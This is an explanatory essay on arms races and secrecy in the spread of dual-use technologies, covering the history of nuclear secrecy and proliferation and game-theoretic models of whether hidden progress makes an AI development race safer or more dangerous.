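# Arms races and secrecy in the spread of dual-use technologies, from nuclear weapons to advanced AI

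## How dual-use technologies spread and what secrecy can hide

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and harmful or military ones. Nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, powers both electricity plants and bombs. Encryption protects bank transfers and also hides the messages of armies and criminals. An AI model that finds security holes in software can help the owner fix them or help an intruder get in. Governments have often tried to keep such capabilities to themselves, and with AI, companies do too. They want to prevent proliferation, the spread of a capability to actors who did not have it.

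The first actor to get a dangerous capability has a monopoly on it until a second actor gets it, even if the second has far less of it. How long the monopoly lasts depends on how much rivals already know, how hard the technology is to make, what leaks, and how badly rivals want it. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years, which doesn't support some strategists' expectation that a lead in AI will keep growing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues against giving up safety rules for the sake of speed, reports one version of this expectation from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that whoever leads in AI first gains compounding advantages that nobody can later overcome.

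### Arms races and technology races

Politicians and newspapers call the competition over AI both a technology race and an arms race. A technology race is a competition to be first with a technology, which need not be a weapon. The term "arms race" is stricter, since it requires rivals to build up weapons in response to each other.

In a 1979 article, Michael Wallace defined an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more nations at the same time, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic pressure. He put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth during a race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. The defence analyst Paul Scharre applied this definition to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He accepts that the United States and China are arguably comparable powers whose defence policies depend on each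 other, as Wallace requires, but finds that military spending on AI is far too low to qualify. Bloomberg Government estimated that the American military spent $5 billion on AI research in the fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget.

That figure is a share, while Wallace's test concerns growth, so it does not settle the matter alone. But the sum is so small that doubling it within a year would have increased the defence budget by only 0.7 per cent. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition", in which the organisation that learns to use the technology gains the advantage.

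Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found broad agreement that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy and not a specific weapon. This is her reading of the literature, not a count. Many of the scholars prefer the wider term "technology race." They do not object to the nuclear comparison itself, since all 43 works draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Military AI is the exception, and many observers expect arms races there. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, asks whether treaties could contain them. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that the leading AI companies are not building weapons and that revenue and market share are the best measures of their success.

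The case for calling AI competition an arms race rests on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a state that gained a decisive advantage from superintelligence could place itself above all others, and the mere possibility could set off an arms race and an intense security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis defined a security dilemma in 1978 as a situation in which the means a state uses to make itself safer make others less safe. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) bases its analogy with arms races on relative power, arguing that when one state arms, its adversary must keep pace or fall behind, and that the same would hold for superintelligence. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what AI will become. Present military budgets do not show an arms race, but they are weak evidence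 of how governments would act if they believed that the first to build a superintelligence would win everything.

Lawfare quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what people want from it. Scharre denies that there is an arms race, but worries that people who believe they are in one may cut short their testing. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that arms races do not reliably lead to war, and that much depends on the rivalry behind the race and on whether weapons favour attack or defence.

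### Five kinds of secret

People used to speak of "the secret" of the atomic bomb. There were at least five:

- That the thing is possible. After Hiroshima every government knew that an atomic bomb works.
- The basic idea. The physicist Leo Szilárd wondered whether to keep the nuclear chain reaction secret as soon as he had thought of it, as Wellerstein recounts in *Knowledge and the Bomb*.
- The design. In the plutonium bomb, shaped explosive charges squeeze a hollow sphere of plutonium until a chain reaction starts.
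- The practical skill. Iranian technicians ruined uranium centrifuges because they assembled them without gloves.
- The amount one has. The United States could not have made a second uranium bomb before January 1946, a fact that nobody could read off the first explosion.

The first of these, proof of feasibility, is the hardest to keep secret, because any public use of the capability reveals it. It also helps a rival considerably, even one who has no design. Before 1945, a government had to decide whether to spend a fortune on a bomb that might never work. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, observes that no later builder has faced this doubt.

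Secret designs may be easier to rediscover than the people guarding them hope. In the "Nth Country Experiment", the Livermore laboratory in California chose three young physicists who knew little about nuclear weapons, allowed them only unclassified sources and asked for a credible bomb design. They produced one, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, but the exercise stopped short of building a bomb.

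Making a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and that documents cannot fully convey. Wartime physicists badly underestimated how much of it they would need. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the bomb design laboratory, because the job would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen. The Edinburgh researchers Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who told this story in The Independent, argue in their academic article *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that if the last designers died without training successors, the world would in an important sense have uninvented nuclear weapons, and anyone who wanted them again would have to do more than copy earlier work.

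Iran's engineers had the materials and plenty of written information for their centrifuges, but they lacked one small piece of knowledge, which was that technicians needed to wear gloves. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, and Iran's spun at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute. Traces of sweat and skin from a technician's fingers were enough to unbalance and destroy one. Carrigan (2007) estimates in *Learning to build the bomb* that the engineers lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks before they found the cause.

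Dennis gives the example of Livermore, which the United States opened as its second weapons laboratory in 1952. Its designers had access to everything that Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to bring down the tower that held the device. These failures are imperfect evidence that written knowledge is not enough, since the designers had also insisted on novel materials and on designs unlike those of Los Alamos. Pakistan is closer to a case of plain copying. If press reports are right, China gave it bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but Dennis sees little sign that this sped up Pakistan's own bomb. He calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" because it delays a programme and leads to failed attempts but seldom stops it.

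The time needed to acquire tacit knowledge changes as a technology ages. In *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"*, Shariati (2008) objected to Carrigan that no permanent line divides tacit from explicit knowledge, because the lesson about gloves became explicit when Carrigan published it. Equipment can also replace skill. Dennis recalls that the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once depended on the one technician in each laboratory with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine to do it.

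### How a capability reaches the next actor

Rivals can discover a technology for themselves. During the years of Western secrecy, two physicists at a Ukrainian institute wrote a letter describing how to build a nuclear bomb and proposing that the Soviet Union secretly start work on an arsenal. They knew nothing of the parallel work abroad, according to the University of Maryland's digital archive. One country's security measures cannot prevent independent discovery, because it doesn't depend on anything leaving that country.

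Dual-use technologies spread most easily through publication. Iraqi scientists got help with their centrifuges from specifications in a report that the engineer Gernot Zippe had written in 1960. Theft gives access to information that nobody publishes. In his *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* (1944), as the archive titles it, the Soviet security chief Vsevolod Merkulov reported that important data on American uranium work had come in during 1942 and 1943. A thief must still acquire the skill to use stolen documents, and the Soviet Union needed four years to build the industry required to carry out its stolen plans.

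Sales and transfers can also pass on skill, if people move with the goods. Carrigan found that in almost every successful nuclear programme, the state sent its own young scientists to foreign laboratories, often under the heading of civilian energy, and then brought them home to work on the programme. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. Foreign recruits hardly ever did significant work in the programmes she studied. Dennis, drawing on a November 2011 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a possible exception, a former Soviet weapons scientist who appears to have taught Iranians to make the electronics for fast detonators.

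Finally, a rival can infer what others are doing from a finished product, which shows what is achievable and sometimes how, or from missing information. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through new foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin, according to a Scientific Russia note on Flyorov's birth in 1913. He would have learned little about how to build a bomb from the missing articles, but their absence was evidence that someone thought a bomb worth hiding. Intelligence reports then confirmed his guess.

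### Controlling knowledge and controlling things

A government can try to slow proliferation by restricting what people tell each other or what they ship. Export controls do both by requiring a licence before goods, software or knowledge pass to foreigners. The European Union's 2021 regulation covers nuclear materials, computers, sensors and aerospace equipment, as well as software, brokering and technical assistance (EUR-Lex, *Dual-use export controls*). American rules also forbid the export of technology that helps others develop nuclear weapons, including research and design, even if no material crosses a border. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) cites these rules in connection with knowledge from fusion research.

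The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further than any export rule. On one reading, it makes information on nuclear weapons "born secret", meaning secret from the moment anyone, anywhere, produces it. A review in Physics World of Wellerstein's work on nuclear secrecy notes that even scientists in allied countries could in principle break the law by thinking of an idea it treats as secret.

Controls of this kind meet two objections. Shariati objects on moral grounds that they divide humanity into those who may know and those who may not, and that the first group appoints itself. The second objection is that knowledge spreads anyway. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* judges that thermonuclear knowledge matters less and less to proliferation as computers improve and the open literature on plasma physics grows. Physical inputs are easier to count and intercept than knowledge. Mark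 and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that scientists had published the foundations of the atomic bomb over decades, and that the hard part was building infrastructure on a scale that governments could supply. Carrigan replies that controlling inputs is not enough either, because people with the know-how can make more of the material.

### What there is to guard in AI

Current AI models consist largely of numbers called model weights, which developers set by training the model on large amounts of data. Training and running a model both take computing power, or compute, which in practice means many specialised chips. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time.

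A model's weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Someone who steals a bomb design still has years of learning ahead, but stolen weights already contain the result of the developer's skill, though the thief still lacks the skill to train the next model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and cannot call the copies back. Hatz notes that nuclear technology has no direct counterpart to this. Other developers keep the file and let customers send requests to the model over the internet.

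Even if a developer keeps a model's file secret, a rival can acquire part of the model's ability by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. This method, called distillation, is a form of inference from a product that requires no understanding of how the original works.

Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction) and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. Chips are easier for a government to control because they are tangible objects from a concentrated supply chain. But Hatz also reports that chips are harder to detect than fissile material because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a model's weights can undermine controls on hardware. Mark and Scher expect the US constitutional protection of free speech to cover algorithms but not weights, and a ban on publishing research would have to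 meet a very strict test in court.

### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to every case, from the nuclear physics of the 1930s to the AI companies of 2026.

1. Who led, and how long did it take the next actor to get the capability?
2. What did the leader keep secret, and did it stay secret? The answer can differ for the idea, the design and the skill.
3. What did the rivals believe about each other, and were they right? A state may race against an opponent who is not running, or rest on a lead that it has already lost.
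4. What did the researchers who objected achieve? Some withheld results, some petitioned or resigned, and others published what their governments wanted to hide.

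## What formal models say about racing when progress is hidden

Rivals in a technology race seldom know exactly how far the others have got. Game theorists use simplified mathematical models to study whether this ignorance makes a race safer or more dangerous. They specify what each competitor wants and can do, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no competitor would want to change on its own. The models cannot forecast the probability of a disaster, because nobody can measure most of the quantities in them, but they show which conclusions follow from which assumptions. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion about whether secrecy makes a race safer.

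### A race decided by a single choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that several later ones build on. A number of teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, a number representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster, which harms every team equally.

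A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D and chooses a safety level s. The laggard can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Its payoff is then just under s − D, the probability that its own AI succeeds. If it stays behind, its payoff is (1 − e)s, where 1 − e is the value it puts on the leader's success and s is the probability of that success. The laggard does better by overtaking if s − D is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

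The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as D/e, up to a maximum of 1, and still win. With any more safety it would lose the race, and with any less it would run extra risk for no benefit. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule for any number of teams, with D as the gap between the top two.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 per cent. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can take full precautions without being overtaken. The laggard never wins but still affects the risk, because the leader cuts precautions only to stay ahead of it.

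Rivals could lower enmity by agreeing to share the prize. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to the model a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If the firms valued the donated money as highly as their own profits, a promise to donate half would halve the effective enmity, which is enough to lower the 80 per cent risk to 60 per cent. But the winner might not keep the promise, since by then it could be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

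### Why more knowledge can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows them all. Each capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in skill tend to outweigh anything a team can gain by cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

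| Maximum capability (μ) and enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A team that does not know whether it is strong or weak has an even chance of winning, so cutting precautions endangers a success it may well have had anyway. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut precautions. The winner is then reckless only if both teams are weak, which becomes rare as μ grows. When teams know both capabilities, the winner is reckless whenever the two are close, and two strong teams can be as close as two weak ones. Doubling μ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk to a quarter if teams know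 only their own capability, but only to a little over half if they know both.

The last row shows an exception that Armstrong and colleagues point out. When enmity and μ are both low, full knowledge is safer than partial knowledge, because a modest lead is then enough for the leader to choose complete safety, and the leader knows it has that lead. The number of teams also affects the risk, which rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five when teams have full knowledge and μ and enmity are both 1.

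These results depend on each team choosing once, at the same time as the others. No team can see a rival cut corners and respond, or slow down only if the others do. It can use what it knows only to decide how much risk to take. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can also hinder the trust an agreement would need, but their model contains no agreements.

### Luck, bluff and frustrated laggards

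In that model the team with the higher score always wins, but in real research a weaker team sometimes succeeds first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Luck matters less as a parameter called decisiveness rises. If one state's score is 0.2 higher than the other's, its chance of winning is 55 per cent at a decisiveness of 1, 73 per cent at 5 and 98 per cent at 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches D/e, so the earlier rule is a special case of this model.

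When luck also affects who wins, public knowledge of both states' capabilities becomes safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as private knowledge, where each state knows only its own capability. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, the ranking of public and private knowledge switches at a decisiveness of about 6. Below that, two close rivals have little reason to cut corners even if they know they are close, because a small gain in speed hardly changes who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end. Openness would then be safest at the start and most dangerous near the end, which is also when governments are most likely to want secrecy.

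Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of their account, in which the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, nearly all of them built after it discovered its mistake.

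They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, both states take fewer precautions, because each state's own precautions then protect it from only part of the risk. The loser is also likely to be the weaker and more reckless of the two.

Capability is fixed in both of these models, so nobody gains by waiting. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), two states learn as the race goes on. Knowledge has three levels, and in each period a state has some chance of moving up one. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At the top level it can deploy without risk.

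Under these assumptions, a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A laggard that hates its rival and has a workable but crude version of the technology may deploy it at once, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and has a better chance of reaching the safe version first. A laggard too weak to win even by taking that risk stays out. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, closeness is the main source of danger when capabilities are known. Which result applies depends mainly on whether the race leaves time to learn.

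Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the danger. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version whenever a single attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard holds back. Above 20 per cent, the leader waits too, and if the two draw level they deploy only the weaker version. Research that cut the risk of an attempt from just above 20 per cent to just below 17 would make the whole race more dangerous, because both states would start deploying the powerful version they had previously held back.

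The effect depends on rivals showing some restraint to begin with. Bitter enemies may deploy their most dangerous version anyway, in which case making it safer does help. The paper suggests that researchers should sometimes hold back small advances in safety until they can reduce the risk substantially. This advice would be hard to follow because a researcher would have to know how close a government was to deploying.

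### When two firms would both slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention, a question raised by the public call that September to pace AI development. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can respond to what they see each other do.

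A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI, and it advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, both firms face the same rate of disaster, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Racing means advancing at full speed. Pacing means that both firms, once level at the threshold, advance at speed g and so stay on it.

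A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If both firms advance together, profits therefore grow at α − β times their speed. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits and h a constant hazard above the threshold. Starting level at the threshold, and measured against current profits, the two courses are worth:

- joint pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
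- joint racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + h)

Pacing is worth more than racing if the danger it avoids, h, is greater than the growth the firms give up by going at speed g instead of 1, which is (1 − g)(α − β). Fudenberg and Koh use an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. Their hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, but it reduces the value of racing by as much as a constant hazard of 0.9 would. Pacing is then worth 0.400 (1/2.5) and racing 0.345 (1/2.9).

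That both firms would be better off pacing does not guarantee that they will do it. With these numbers there are three regions:

- **Hazard below 0.5: only racing.** A firm that races forever gets at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does, and this is more than pacing offers. No promise to pace can last.
- **Hazard from 0.5 to 1: racing or pacing.** Each firm will pace if it expects the other to do so, and will race if it expects the other to race.
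- **Hazard above 1: only pacing.** The upper limit is (1 − g)α. Beyond it, a leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never slows.

The example, at 0.9, falls in the middle region. Suppose a firm with a small lead slows to the threshold speed, the other races until it draws level, and then both race. The leader gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing from the start. It will slow down only if it expects the rival to slow down too once they are level. A threat makes this expectation credible, because both firms pace only while the pattern holds and race forever if either breaks it.

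Pacing of this kind is demanding because the leader has to let its rival catch up. The leader also has to start in time. If it is already far past the threshold, waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued exposure to danger, so it keeps racing.

Faster safety research favours pacing here. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.9 is now in the region where only pacing survives. This does not contradict the warning from Stafford and colleagues, because the two models represent safety research differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it raises the level of capability that firms can reach without danger, so they give up less growth by staying there. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it makes a reckless deployment somewhat less reckless.

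Not all models find that danger encourages restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a larger catastrophe does not deter racing if everyone suffers it alike, because the loss affects the payoffs from deploying and waiting equally and so cancels out of the decision. Tan assumes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will keep accelerating and the second to arrive gets almost nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the leader can reduce the danger by stopping, because the danger depends only on the most capable firm.

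Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of being first. In their model, the sides choose before the race has begun. A government that believes its rival will press on regardless has reason to think like Tan's players, so each side's beliefs about the other may matter more than the size of the disaster.

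### What it costs to see a rival's progress late

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. In their model, a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys the new capability, which produces neither profits nor danger until then.

A firm that has promised to pace can race during the lag without its rival noticing. If the lag is L, the firm gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can respond. The rival then races too, but it cannot close the gap because neither firm can go faster than full speed. The first firm keeps its lead, and the higher profits that come with it, until a disaster happens.

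The same example shows how much this matters. Pacing is worth 0.400. With a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the following values for cheating:

| Lag before the rival sees the progress | Value of cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.5 | 0.395 |
| 1 | 0.410 |

A firm starts to gain from cheating when the lag reaches about 0.61, which gives it a hidden lead of about 0.3. Time in the model has no fixed length in months, so this threshold can't be converted into a disclosure deadline for a real company. But the longer progress stays hidden, the harder it is to keep both firms pacing.

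The lag matters only when the hazard is in a middle range. If the hazard is too low, the firms race even when they can see everything. If it is high enough, they can sustain pacing at any lag, because neither would gain by racing alone. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that, in between, companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models, follow their work from inside. This would make pacing possible but not certain, since two firms that expect each other to race will still race.

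Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it can make restraint possible. The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. In the earlier model, teams learn how strong their rivals are just before an irrevocable choice, and two teams that find themselves close in strength both skimp on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms know they start level, but the lag hides whether the other is keeping to the pace, and each can act on what it finds out. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise observe that information has different effects where agreements are possible, since states can then make their own conduct depend on each other's.

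Disclosure is therefore most useful when paired with an agreement on how to respond. Without one, two companies could simply learn from a public ranking of capabilities that they are nearly tied. *The IAEA Solution* analyses another use of information, a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between them.

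### What the models leave out

Fudenberg and Koh's model, including its results on monitoring, covers only two firms. A third firm that did not pace could become the most capable of the three and bring the danger back for everyone. Stafford and colleagues tried three players in numerical examples and found that, at moderate levels of enmity, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a three-way tie or a single leader. Results for two players may therefore be a poor guide to an industry with half a dozen firms.

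The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also know where the safety threshold is and how fast the hazard rises above it, while real developers disagree about both. If one firm in their example put the hazard at 0.4 instead of 0.9, it would expect a payoff of 0.417 from racing and 0.400 from pacing, so it would race whatever its rival promised or an inspector reported. Monitoring cannot resolve this kind of disagreement, but shared evidence about the hazard might.

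Another simplifying assumption is that a hidden model is harmless until its developer deploys it. If models can do damage during internal use, a lag gives the other firm less warning of the danger and more reason to suspect cheating.

Competitors in these models cannot steal or copy from each other, which is a serious limitation for a study of how technologies spread. If a leader has poor security, its hidden progress might already have reached its rival, which would reduce the advantage of racing in secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest adding espionage to the model, and note that Soviet spying probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two.

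In these models, every state or firm acts as a single person with a single aim, with no employees who disagree with the leadership, refuse to do the work or tell outsiders about it. In practice, what a rival can see may depend on individual scientists, who have sometimes had to decide for themselves whether to publish.

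## Physicists' secrecy and the feared German bomb, 1933–1945

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd tried to keep nuclear weapons from spreading before anyone knew whether they were possible. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in September 1933, five years before the discovery of fission (Bernstein, *Leo Szilard*, 1987). A neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, would strike an atom and release two neutrons, which would strike two more atoms and release four, and so on. Szilárd did not know which element would behave like this, but he applied for a patent in 1934 anyway. He warned the British government that the idea might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones, and persuaded it to keep the patent secret.

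Historians disagree about what Szilárd wanted from the patent. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Spencer Weart describes it as the only means a scientist then had of controlling the use of his work. Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that he thinks Szilárd was trying to get military experts to look at the idea and pay for research. The experts did neither. Secrecy in Britain could not stop others from having the same idea. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had it independently in 1934, according to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022).

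In 1935 Szilárd proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic about the plan. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from his patents.

### The pact that failed in April 1939

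In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons can split uranium atoms. The news reached America in January, and Szilárd now had a candidate for his chain reaction. Ord reports that Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California also saw the possibility, all within about a week of each other. None of them knew whether a splitting atom releases enough neutrons to keep the reaction going.

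Szilárd asked Fermi to keep fission work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilárd later recalled that both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilárd took it to mean assuming that the danger was real.

On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Joliot-Curie that a cable might follow if the physicists in New York agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and when Fermi wrote to Paris, he mentioned his own fission experiments but not secrecy. The French assumed that Szilárd had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons, but did not say how many.

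Fermi and Szilárd's group at Columbia University had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilárd and Edward Teller argued for withholding the papers. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority, and asked the journal to delay publication.

Szilárd's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would submit papers as usual, but journals would not print them until it was safe. The submission date would prove who had been first, removing one strong motive for publishing, the fear of losing credit. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive copies. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its future results.

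Joliot-Curie refused, and Weart gives several reasons. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he needed to be first to raise money for nuclear power, which seemed much closer than a bomb. He doubted that copies passing around four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. The request also came from two refugees rather than from Fermi or another leading physicist in America. A press release had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the French discovery, so he thought the secret was out. Szilárd corrected the mistake by cable, but Joliot-Curie answered, "my opinion is to publish now". The Columbia group then released its papers too.

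Weart found that only these two groups were doing this kind of experiment, though both believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem. The plan had therefore needed only one more important laboratory to agree.

On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes the response over the following week. A physicist in Göttingen wrote to the German education ministry, and two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. On 29 April the ministry held a secret conference, which decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. In London, a minister had already asked officials to obtain whatever uranium they could from Belgium. By the summer the German army had a nuclear research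 office, while no other great power had a military office devoted to fission.

Publication set off these programmes, but withholding the paper would probably have delayed them by only months, because newspapers had already reported the idea of a chain reaction and any well-equipped laboratory could have counted the neutrons. In June the Berlin physicist Siegfried Flügge published a review concluding that a large enough mass of uranium could explode violently.

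### What American physicists held back in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Journals in the United States, which was neutral, continued to publish fission research. Szilárd asked the US government's small uranium committee to organise censorship. The committee had been set up after he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt. He suggested extra pay for young physicists, who would lose most by not publishing. In April 1940, at one of the committee's rare meetings, an admiral suggested that the physicists might censor themselves.

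By then Szilárd was holding back his own calculations, which suggested that a nuclear reactor would work. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, but absorbs very few of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had just found that pure graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs few enough. When Szilárd asked Fermi not to publish the result, Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who handled the group's administration, sided with Szilárd this time, and Fermi kept the result secret.

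In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilárd a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element, later named plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Uranium bombs need uranium-235, a rare form that is very expensive to separate from ordinary uranium because the two are chemically identical, but plutonium can be separated from uranium chemically. Szilárd understood the paper's importance better than Turner did, and Turner agreed to delay publication.

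On 15 June, however, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had not connected their work with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already writing to journal editors, asking them to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing. The committee passed harmless papers and circulated the others privately, promising to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks, without government involvement, it controlled everything American physicists published on fission.

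Ord's history makes it possible to compare what the Americans did with what others knew:

| Result | American physicists | Physicists elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite makes a good moderator | Withheld it in spring 1940 | Soviet physicists published a correct value in 1940; British and German physicists measured it wrongly |
| Reactors could make plutonium for bombs | Withheld it in May 1940 | Germans worked it out in July 1940 and the British in early 1941; the Soviets learned it from spies in 1943 |
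| Uranium can be turned into neptunium | Published it in June 1940 | Germans isolated neptunium by May 1941; the Soviets noticed the American paper only in 1943 |

Despite Turner's silence, German physicists had the idea of plutonium within two months. But Soviet physicists overlooked the neptunium paper for three years because they did not yet know why it mattered.

### Whether the graphite secret misled Germany

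Weart's largest claim for the secrecy campaign is that publishing Fermi's measurement of how much graphite absorbs neutrons might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe reported a value more than twice Fermi's, perhaps because Bothe's graphite was impure. German physicists gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Their main source was a single plant in occupied Norway, which the Allies sabotaged repeatedly.

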